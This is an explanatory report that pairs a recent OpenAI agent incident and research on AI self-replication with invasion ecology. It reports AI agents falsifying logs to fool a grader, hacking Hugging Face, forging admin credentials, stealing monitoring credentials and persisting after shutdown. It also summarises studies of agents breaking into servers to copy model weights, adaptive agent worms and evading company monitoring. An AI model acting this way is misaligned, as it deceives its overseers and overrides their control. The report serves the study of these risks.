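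Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those flags and passed, because the grader did not check how they had found each flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the grader would check this. Agents put a great deal of effort into ways of deceiving the check they expected, and as a result about 7% of the logs that the investigators read contain falsified entries, all apparently small tests.

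The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same misunderstanding. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how the grader worked was a stronger motive. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and it judged that around 60% were mainly looking for information about the grader and roughly 30% for solutions or other agents' logs. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

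OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. This effect is hard to separate from that of the unsolvable tasks, since an agent that cannot solve its task keeps going until it reaches its limit.

### What the agents had learned in training

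Neither factor explains why the agents hacked a company instead of giving up. OpenAI looks to their training for an explanation. It had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and when it reviewed the training logs, it found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for breaking rules. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to get the original, copied it and received the reward. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

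This fits Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, but OpenAI's evidence is weaker because the company observed a trend in training and did not run a comparison. OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed.

It lists two causes besides reward hacking and persistence on impossible tasks. One is the unauthorised communication, which it attributes to training in which agents were supposed to work together. The other is that agents adopted one another's goals. For example, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, and another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A message from an unfamiliar agent apparently worked much like an instruction from an operator.

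Instructions from the real operator might have helped. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In early experiments, running the model with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI hadn't used either in the July runs.

### Cleaning up

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19. In the early hours of July 20, they disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised and started rebuilding the whole affected cluster, with its database and storage. OpenAI later removed the package store from that research environment. It also had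 to clear files from an account that agents had been using on an outside storage service. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

OpenAI then turned to the internal model, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But on July 29 it found another checkpoint from the same family, a copy of the weights saved during training, that was still in light use. This was six days after staff had reported the shutdown, and the copy was on OpenAI's own systems, where it controlled every machine.

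OpenAI has since redesigned how it isolates agents and shuts down tests. Both needed work because the agents' activity had resumed twice that month after it should have ended.

The first time was after the rebuild of July 6, which erased the old messages. Agents had a new board less than three days later. The conditions that produced the old board had changed little, because agents still had tasks they could not solve and a shared store where they could leave messages. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board also ran on a model it had trained while the old board existed. The rebuild did not remove whatever the model had learned in that period.

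On July 13, agents stole the key that the package store uses to sign administrators' passes. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found the key material and code for forging passes. Earlier agents had left both in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents forged a new pass, and agents became administrators for the second time. They could keep making passes for as long as the store accepted that key, so deleting accounts would not have kept them out for long.

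Agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster that day. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier.

Even so, the agents never established themselves. They ran on OpenAI's machines, and the board grew on July 10 and 11 because OpenAI launched more of them. When many runs ended early on July 12, activity on the board dropped. But what the agents had left behind remained, and Wijk and colleagues mention a later group of agents that rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages.

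### How reliable the account is

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them.

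The figures about the attack are more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined it. The logs OpenAI first supplied covered only about 30% of the attack, but by the third visit the researchers had a nearly complete set. To test it, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. Nobody can check an agent's reasons for joining the attack in the same way.

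Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the logs dated from July 7 or later. The public has only OpenAI's account of the first board in May, the causes in training, and the break-in of July 19. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, in some drafting decisions, they took into account that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

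OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident, but its report includes many embarrassing details, such as the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. OpenAI's account has also changed. On July 21 it called the main model "pre-release", and a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

### Were these agent "civilizations"?

Some commentators described the incident in grander terms. The Dwarkesh Podcast said that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations got started" at OpenAI, each emerging from the remains of the last. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to this language, pointing out that an agent is only a fairly simple program that runs a language model in a loop. He first explained the "swarm" as a common technique in which one loop hands parts of its job to others. On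 September 1, after reading the METR and Redwood report more closely, he corrected this explanation. OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops, and these had begun leaving messages for one another, which he calls the most unexpected part of the incident.

Newport also distrusts the quotations from the agents' reasoning. Studies have found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer, and a model trained on a lot of science fiction about rogue AI may imitate it. This is a good reason to be careful about claims of what the agents "wanted", including the finding that most of them were targeting the grader. It matters much less for the rest of the account, because the messages, the forged passes and the 41 servers are in the records whatever the agents were "thinking". One reader replied to Newport that describing agents as having goals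 is still useful because it helps people predict what they will do. For instance, if the agents had not "believed" that the grader would check their methods, they would probably have submitted their flags and stopped.

Each board depended on OpenAI to keep launching agents, and a trained model and some leftover files linked one board to the next. "Civilization" is a poor word for what happened, mainly because it suggests something that could continue by itself.

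Newport's main concern is responsibility. He argues that companies should stop running such experiments, that regulators should hold them liable for the damage, and that having a person work interactively with a model would be a safer way to improve cybersecurity. Other readers answered that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and that companies should run agents more carefully instead of giving them up. But people at OpenAI chose to run these agents without the usual filters, on a shared store, for days at a time, and some of those people had seen the message board weeks before the breach.

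## How agents could copy themselves and keep running

Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, an established population of agents would have to make its own replacements on machines that somebody else pays for. Ordinary software did this decades ago without being able to plan.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network. He meant it to spread widely without attracting attention. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, the worm checked whether each new machine already had a copy, and normally moved on if it did. Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. Copies piled up until computers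 at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris got one number wrong in his worm and couldn't correct it after releasing it. Programmers cleared the worm within days because it had only a few ways into a machine, and they could close them all. An agent can look for new ways in, but copying it requires moving much more data.

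### Four routes

An agent might multiply by copying its model and harness, copying only the harness, or recruiting existing agents without copying either.

The most literal way for an agent to copy itself is to copy its own weights. The weights of a commercial model such as Claude are stored on the developer's servers, so the agent would need access to the file, a way to send it out, and specialised hardware at the other end. The developer can stop this by guarding the file. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve any access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

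An agent can do without the guarded file by installing an open-weight model on machines it has taken over. For this it needs a way into computers with enough GPUs, the chips that run large models. No company can withdraw the model, so the machines' owners have to block this route. They can fix known security flaws promptly and divide their networks so that one compromised computer can't reach all the others.

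Running on stolen accounts requires much less, because the copy can be just a harness that sends text to a commercial model and charges the cost to someone else. Human thieves already do this. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to pay for public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. But each copy depends on an account that the owner or provider can cancel, and copies that share a stolen key would all stop together.

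The last route is for an agent to pass on instructions that recruit other agents. Zha and Wang tested this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), using three open-source agent frameworks. Text planted where one agent would read it spread to others over three hops and crossed between frameworks, without any human action after the start. Earlier researchers had shown something similar among AI email assistants. Zha and Wang have published few detailed success rates, so it is hard to say how often this would work outside a laboratory.

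This route needs agents that are already running and that read text from strangers, save notes and send messages. Zha and Wang's defence restricts what can enter an agent's saved memory and what the agent may do after reading outside material. It blocked every chain of infection they had demonstrated, and the agents could still do their ordinary work.

OpenAI's message boards show that agents can recruit one another without an attacker. OpenAI agents also did this outside the company's own systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. But recruitment only spreads behaviour and adds no new agents, so it cannot sustain a population on its own. If operators stopped launching agents, the supply of recruits would run out.

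### From one copy to a population

In 2024 METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. First, agents end up running outside anyone's control, perhaps because someone stole or published their weights. They then earn or steal money and computing time, and use these to run more copies. Finally, they have to keep enough copies running while companies and governments try to shut them down. Agents that fail at any stage die out, as when a copy cannot pay its hosting bill and is shut off at the end of the month.

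RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides the ability in much the same way. Its tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, deploying them on new machines and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. That is a generous standard for success, and RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a model could pass many of the tests and still fail to do the whole job in sequence.

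In the institute's wider figures, success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have seen attempts, but in situations designed to elicit them. In one study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of machines and came under operational pressure.

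Agents seem to be weak at making money legally. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could. In four runs it earned nothing. Agents that stole computing time would not need an income, but they would have to keep replacing machines as the owners took them back.

Developers have given replication less weight over the years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version no longer includes it among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not hold up a release, and METR gave a dedicated threshold for it lower priority.

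There is a reasonable case for these changes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a 2025 study arguing that being able to copy itself does not alone make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more. A hundred idle copies of a booking assistant, for example, would only waste electricity. But the companies made the changes before anyone had shown a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy there.

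### The Palisade study

That demonstration came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do autonomously. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single instruction to break into a server and install a complete model and harness on it, then left them alone. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

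Runs in which the model refused the task are left out of the percentages below.

| Model | Released | Weights it installed | Runs | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
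| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year, mostly because they got better at moving a huge file and getting unfamiliar software to run. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the model's files across in only eight. Opus 4.6 gained control in all but one of its runs and copied the files in each of those runs. The targets were too easy to show much about whether the models got better at breaking in.

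If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to about 15%, because it refused in 46 of 82 runs. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40 runs, and its rate falls to 72%. Qwen3.5-122B refused in more than half of its runs, but its weights are public, and anyone who has them can train it to stop refusing.

"Self-replication" is a misleading description of the 81%. Claude and GPT are closed models, and the agents could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A successful run left the target with this weaker model and instructions to carry on, rather than a copy of Claude. Any further steps would depend on Qwen's ability, so the 81% describes only the first step. The Qwen models did copy themselves, weights included.

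Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine after a successful installation and used it as the starting point for attacks on a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. At these rates, a single chain with one try at each step would get through all three about once in a thousand times, though an agent that could keep trying would do better.

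A separate demonstration used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one instruction on the first machine, the model copied itself to the other three in turn, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This shows that a model can make a chain of copies without further human help, but not how often it would succeed.

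### A worm that works out its own attacks

The Palisade agents moved along a line of targets that the researchers had chosen. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent find its own targets in a network. They built the network to imitate a company's, with 33 virtual machines (a mix of Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices), and sealed it off from the outside. Every machine had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real companies. The worm's harness ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

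The team did this 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. Those copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven in two of the runs.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to break in succeeded, mostly because the small model wrote faulty code. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried the same machine again later. It was also tested against three machines with flaws made public after its model's training had ended. Given the public information about those flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders stopped Morris's worm and later ones, such as WannaCry in 2017, by closing the particular holes those worms used. If defenders closed one hole, this worm could look for another.

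The main experiment did not quite show the "self-sustaining" process that Guan and colleagues describe. They had only 30 GPUs for many simultaneous runs, so the worm's model ran on the lab's own shared pool throughout, even after the worm had captured machines that were supposed to have GPUs. They tested separately whether the worm could install its model on a captured GPU, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm has therefore completed each step, but it has not yet run for a week entirely on captured computing power. Its 88% success rate for copying itself onto machines it controlled also depended a lot on tools the researchers had built for that step.

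The count of 20.4 copies doesn't show how many could run independently, because only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a GPU. A copy on a security camera, for example, is a harness that sends its requests to a model on another machine. In a real outbreak on such a network, most copies would depend on a handful of machines, and switching those off would stop the rest from acting unless they could reach a GPU outside the network.

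### How far the objections hold for small models

Outside experts quoted by Live Science were less alarmed by the Palisade study than the researchers who ran it. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, called it "an agentic system performing a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. The instruction matters when judging whether an agent would start copying itself unprompted, but much less when judging the risk from criminals, who would give the same instruction.

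A more serious objection is that the targets were weak, and using a small model doesn't answer it. Each Palisade target had a single simple flaw and none of the defences that companies usually run, and it stored login details where a real website rarely would. The agents also knew the target's name. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, which they did not test.

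The worm in the Toronto-led study had a harder task because it had to find each machine's flaw. But every machine it encountered had one, no security software was monitoring them, and every machine could connect to every other. In answers published alongside their paper, Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm's spread. Neither study gives a good estimate of how far an agent would spread through a well-run company's network.

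File size is a strong objection for the largest models, but it is getting weaker as small models improve. Watkins said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos would need too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present. Even Qwen3.5-122B is awkward to copy, because it is about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B is smaller and needs only one, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, yet it succeeded more often than the larger model. Air and colleagues say it could run on the best consumer graphics cards. In the worm's design, a machine without a GPU doesn't need the model file.

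The evidence is most mixed for the objection that copying would create visible network traffic. A 119-gigabyte file crossing an accountancy firm's network at night ought to attract attention, but people at companies that work with AI move such files every day, and those companies also have the most GPUs. The worm left clear traces that monitoring software could look for, but Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might leave fewer.

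Defenders also have to notice an intrusion in time. Air and colleagues found that making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. The worm was much slower because it had to study each machine, and it took about five days to reach half the network. That is slow compared with older worms, but still only about half the estimated detection time.

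### Unauthorised copies inside AI companies

Unlike a computer worm, an agent inside an AI company starts on a network full of GPUs, often with the permissions of the employee who launched it. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could use that position to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

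METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal deployment. But they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain lasting power. 80,000 Hours suggests that an agent would most likely start a rogue deployment in 2026 because it ran out of computing time before finishing its task. The deployment would also be small, since a METR researcher found that roughly one copy of a leading model could run unnoticed at Anthropic.

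Keeping a copy running would be much harder than starting one, because the agent would have to avoid every serious mistake for weeks while several kinds of records of its activity accumulated. The researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile model. He found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but estimated that Anthropic would catch such a model within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic's best internal models were also poor at judging strategy, scoring close to chance when METR asked them to tell 16 good plans for defeating the monitoring from 16 bad ones.

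METR expected this protection to weaken within months and planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026. In October it published the narrower *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and call their review "relatively lightweight", so it does not update the comparison of the four companies.

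OpenAI's July incident is a better test of METR's March assessment, though an imperfect one because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. The incident partly supports the assessment, because the agents did not last long once responders began to investigate. But by September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The July agents had also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and a rogue deployment with that kind of access might survive an investigation for longer than METR thought possible.

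## How introduced species establish and spread

No population of AI agents has yet established itself, so nobody can measure how often one would fail to do so. Ecologists can measure the failure rate for plants and animals because people have carried thousands of species to new places, some of them repeatedly, and records of the outcomes go back to the nineteenth century.

### The barriers

Botanists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers a plant has to cross, while zoologists described it as a series of stages an animal passes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two. Its stages are transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Each stage has at least one barrier, and a species has to cross all of them to become invasive.

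Most species never leave their native range because people never carry them across the geographic barriers around it. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that people had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates to the other.

The next barrier is one that people put up, such as a cage or a fence. Most house plants never get past it. Cultivation is probably a lower barrier than captivity, since a gardener rarely tries to stop a shrub's seeds from blowing away. Many species skip this barrier. For example, ships carry huge numbers of marine animals in their ballast water and pump them straight into foreign harbours.

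To establish a population in the wild, an organism has to survive and reproduce, and its descendants have to keep replacing themselves. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has failed at several of these stages. In Britain, escaped cage birds soon die. On Tresco, one of the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people fed and sheltered them. In Florida, budgerigars established themselves and spread quite widely, then declined for unknown reasons.

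To spread, a species must be able to reach new places and live in them. The further it goes, the less these places tend to resemble where it started. As Blackburn and colleagues point out, a spreading species therefore has to establish itself repeatedly. They leave harm out of their scheme because a species can do damage without completing every stage. A single fox did damage on Garden Island, off Western Australia, without founding a population.

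### How many species get through

The best-known estimate of how many introduced species become pests is the tens rule. Pearson (2024) reports in *Biological Invasions* that Williamson and Fitter used early databases in 1996 to show that about 10% of arriving species survive in the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become pests. By this rule, about one arriving species in a thousand becomes a pest.

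The rule is hard to test because ecologists disagree about where each step begins and ends, and about whether "invasive" means spreading or harmful. *The spread of non‐native species*, a 2025 review, adds that ecologists have no widely accepted threshold for "spread" either.

Introduced vertebrates establish and spread far more often than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer found that about half of introduced vertebrate species established, and about half of those spread. That means about one introduced species in four spread, compared with one in a hundred under the rule. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) reports similar success rates worldwide, with mammals and birds both well above 10%.

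The tens rule is less inaccurate for plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested the last step, from established to invasive, with a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the American research centre they work with, gives an average rate of 17–25% worldwide. The rate was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands.

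Insects fit the rule better, at least for establishment. The US National Academies cite an estimate that about 10% of introduced insect species establish themselves. Even insects that specialists carefully choose to release against a pest establish only about a third of the time.

All these rates depend on someone having recorded the failures. A landowner who released deer probably wrote it down, but no one recorded the beetle that arrived in a crate and died within a week. The true success rate for small creatures that arrive unseen is therefore probably lower than the recorded rate.

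In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) reviewed published tests of six leading hypotheses, and the tens rule was among the three with weaker support. The rule is roughly right that most species fail, if every species that arrives is counted. But it gives a customs officer no reason to assume that a new mammal is safe to admit.

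### Why numbers predict better than traits

No trait or set of traits explains the success of introduced plants everywhere, though seed size helps explain it in certain groups. Much depends on the place. Frost tolerance, for example, helps a plant in Norway but not in Singapore. Ecologists spent decades looking for traits that predict which species will invade, and in 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker tried to describe the "ideal weed". Pearson reports that researchers have largely abandoned this idea.

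Propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals people introduce and how often, is a better predictor. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn argued for it in an influential 2005 paper. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006), Jeschke and Strayer wrote that ecologists knew of no other generally strong determinant.

Releasing more individuals protects a population against bad luck. If someone releases four birds, a cat or one cold night can kill them all, but a flock of 400 would probably survive both. A larger group also tends to bring more genetic variety. Repeated releases help too, because a flock released in a mild spring may establish itself even if the previous autumn's flock died.

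*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of plants and animals. On average, larger introductions were more likely to succeed in every subset of the data analysed. The clearest evidence comes from 11 experiments in which researchers decided how many individuals to release. Each tenfold increase in the number released multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. For example, if ten individuals had a 20% chance of establishing, 100 would have about a 73% chance.

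The size of a released group mattered most between 10 and 100 individuals. Groups of close to 10 usually failed to establish and groups of close to 100 usually succeeded, though neither outcome was certain. In 1889 and 1892, people released 35 pairs of starlings near Portland, Oregon, and *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand* concludes that they died out. Starlings now live all over the United States because releases in New York succeeded after earlier ones there had failed.

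Some ecologists doubt the historical evidence, much of which comes from birds that settlers' societies released in New Zealand. In 2019 Moulton and Cropper argued that introduced birds showed no real effect of propagule pressure. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a reply to them, reanalysed the data and found a highly significant effect. The experiments answer the doubt better because they don't rely on incomplete old records.

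The critics have a point about the size of the effect, which Cassey and colleagues found was noticeably weaker in studies that also accounted for other factors. Propagule pressure may partly stand in for some of those factors, such as how many young a species has each year.

A large introduction can also hide a species' weakness. Pearson describes how a plant that native plants would otherwise crowd out can persist while people keep introducing it, then dwindle when they stop. Until then, an ecologist counting plants in a field may not be able to tell it from one that could sustain itself.

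### Decades of scarcity

An established species can stay scarce for so long that people assume it is harmless. Ecologists call this period a lag phase. *Population growth lags in introduced species* gives the example of the Eurasian collared dove, which was spreading through Syria and Turkey in the sixteenth century and then lagged for about 200 years. Researchers attribute its sudden expansion to a changing climate and to people altering more land. *The impacts of biological invasions* cites an analysis of 197 introduced plants in which lags ranged from 3 to 140 years.

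Exponential growth explains part of the delay before people notice an introduced species. Ten insects whose numbers double every year would become about 10,000 after ten years and 10 million after twenty. Their growth rate never changes, but a gardener might notice nothing for the first decade. Pearson thinks this could account for much of the variation between species, because some breed much faster than others.

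In other cases, something holds the population back until conditions change. Individuals in a sparse population may have trouble finding mates, which is one form of Allee effect. A plant may have to wait until an insect that can pollinate it arrives. A population may also need many generations to adapt to its new surroundings, though crossing with a related species can speed this up. Pearson mentions a hybrid cordgrass that became a serious pest this way.

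Some long lags may only be delays in noticing that a species has spread. A study of woody plants in Europe put the average lag at 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. It measured the time from a plant's appearance on planting lists to its appearance in botanists' published surveys, and those surveys could be decades apart. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* points out this weakness and reports much shorter lags from experimental plantings in Hawai'i, where the planting dates were known.

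A ground beetle introduced to the Kerguelen Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, is better evidence that lags are real. It arrived at Port-Couvreux in 1913. In 1939 an entomologist found it in large numbers there, but not at any of the many other sites they searched in the archipelago. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* describes its later spread and cites an average lag of 11.8 years for 35 other introduced insects.

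Nobody can yet predict when a lag will end, or whether it will. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* describes harmless species and future invaders as "indistinguishable" for this reason. This makes control hardest to justify early on, when it costs least.

### The spongy moth in Massachusetts

The spongy moth, long known in America as the gypsy moth, is native to Eurasia, and its caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. In the 1860s, disease was killing silkworms and the Civil War had disrupted the cotton supply. According to the State of Connecticut's *The Gypsy Moth*, several American insect enthusiasts were therefore looking for other moths that could produce silk.

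One of them was Leopold Trouvelot, a Frenchman living in Medford, near Boston. Burgess (1917), in *Suppression of the Gipsy and Brown-Tail Moths and Its Value to States*, writes that Trouvelot brought in a few gypsy moth egg clusters in about 1869. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Gypsy moth caterpillars once again wreak havoc in western Massachusetts* says he tried to cross the moth with the silkworm to get a silk producer that could stand the New England climate.

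Trouvelot tried to contain the insects with nets and cages in his backyard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Unwelcome Guests*, but some got out, and nobody knows exactly how. Dixon and Foltz (1985) write in *The Gypsy Moth, Lymantria Dispar (L.)* that the cages were inside his house. Trouvelot understood that the escape was serious but could not convince anyone else. He gave up keeping insects and became an astronomer.

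For the next ten years, people saw only scattered moths around Medford and neighbouring Malden. *Ocneria dispar L. in Nordamerika* (1900), a German account, says that only Trouvelot paid attention to them. In 1880 the caterpillars began to do noticeable damage in gardens and tree plantings. The first major outbreak came in 1889.

In 1890, about 21 years after the moth escaped, Massachusetts began a campaign to eradicate it. The campaign ended in 1901, according to Spear's *The Great Gypsy Moth War* (2005), and the moth survived. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle* repeats an estimate that the moth spread only 500 metres in about its first 20 years. That estimate is probably too low, given the early sightings around Malden, but the state would certainly have had far less ground to clear in 1870 than in 1890.

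The females of this European strain cannot fly, but young caterpillars drift on the wind, and people carry egg clusters long distances on vehicles, firewood and garden furniture. *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America*, a US Forest Service page, estimates that the moth advanced 9.5 kilometres a year from 1900 to 1915, 2.8 from 1916 to 1965, and 20.9 from 1966 to 1989. At those rates it advanced about 800 kilometres in total, most of it in the last 24 years, so 50 years of slow spread did not mean that the invasion was nearly over.

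The moth also turned up in Michigan in the early 1960s, far ahead of the main population, and attempts to eradicate it there failed. Its range now includes the entire northeastern United States and parts of the Southeast, the Midwest, and eastern Canada.

### The African honeybees in Brazil

Trouvelot was an amateur, but the African honeybees escaped from professional researchers who knew the bees could be dangerous. European honeybees had never done very well in Brazil's tropical climate. In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported queens from southern and eastern Africa, hoping to breed a bee that would produce more honey. African colonies defend their nests much more fiercely than European ones, and Kerr meant to breed out this trait.

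His team kept the colonies in a forest near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo, with a grid over each hive entrance. Workers could squeeze through, but a queen was too big. The grid was enough to contain a whole colony because bees that leave to start a new nest need a queen.

By Kerr's account, a visiting beekeeper removed the grids in 1957 because they were hindering the worker bees. The visitor apparently did not know that the grids were there to keep the queens in. Before the team noticed, 26 colonies had swarmed into the forest with their queens. The grids had worked until then, but a visitor could take them off by hand. Brazilian beekeepers also seem to have received African stock from the researchers, so the escaped swarms may not have been the only founders.

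Unlike the moth, these bees had no long lag. A swarm starts a colony with thousands of workers to build the nest and find food. Its queen has usually mated already and carries enough sperm to last her for years. Beekeepers had also brought European honeybees to Brazil long before, which made this introduction easier because the queen's daughters could mate with them.

The researchers knew about the escape almost at once, but they had no practical way to recover swarms from a forest. Kerr reportedly expected the bees to interbreed with the local ones and become gentler. They did interbreed, but the offspring kept much of the African bees' behaviour and spread through the tropics at several hundred kilometres a year. The United States and Mexico did not set traps in southern Mexico to hold them back until the late 1980s, about 30 years after the escape, and the traps at best slowed them down.

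The bees reached Texas in 1990, more than 7,500 kilometres from Rio Claro, and later spread to Arizona and California. Cold winters seem to have limited them at both ends of their range. They have stung hundreds of people to death. After beekeepers learned to handle them and moved their hives away from houses, the bees also improved honey production in Brazil, as Kerr had hoped.

### What the successful species cost

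*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of established introduced species at more than 37,000, with about 200 new ones recorded every year. The report, from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, gives evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, just under a tenth.

Roy and colleagues found that the share of introduced species that are invasive ranges from 6% for plants to 22% for invertebrates. The plant figure is far below Pfadenhauer and Bradley's 17–25%. Roy and colleagues count a species as invasive only if a study has documented harm, and many introduced plants have not been studied closely, which may explain much of the difference.

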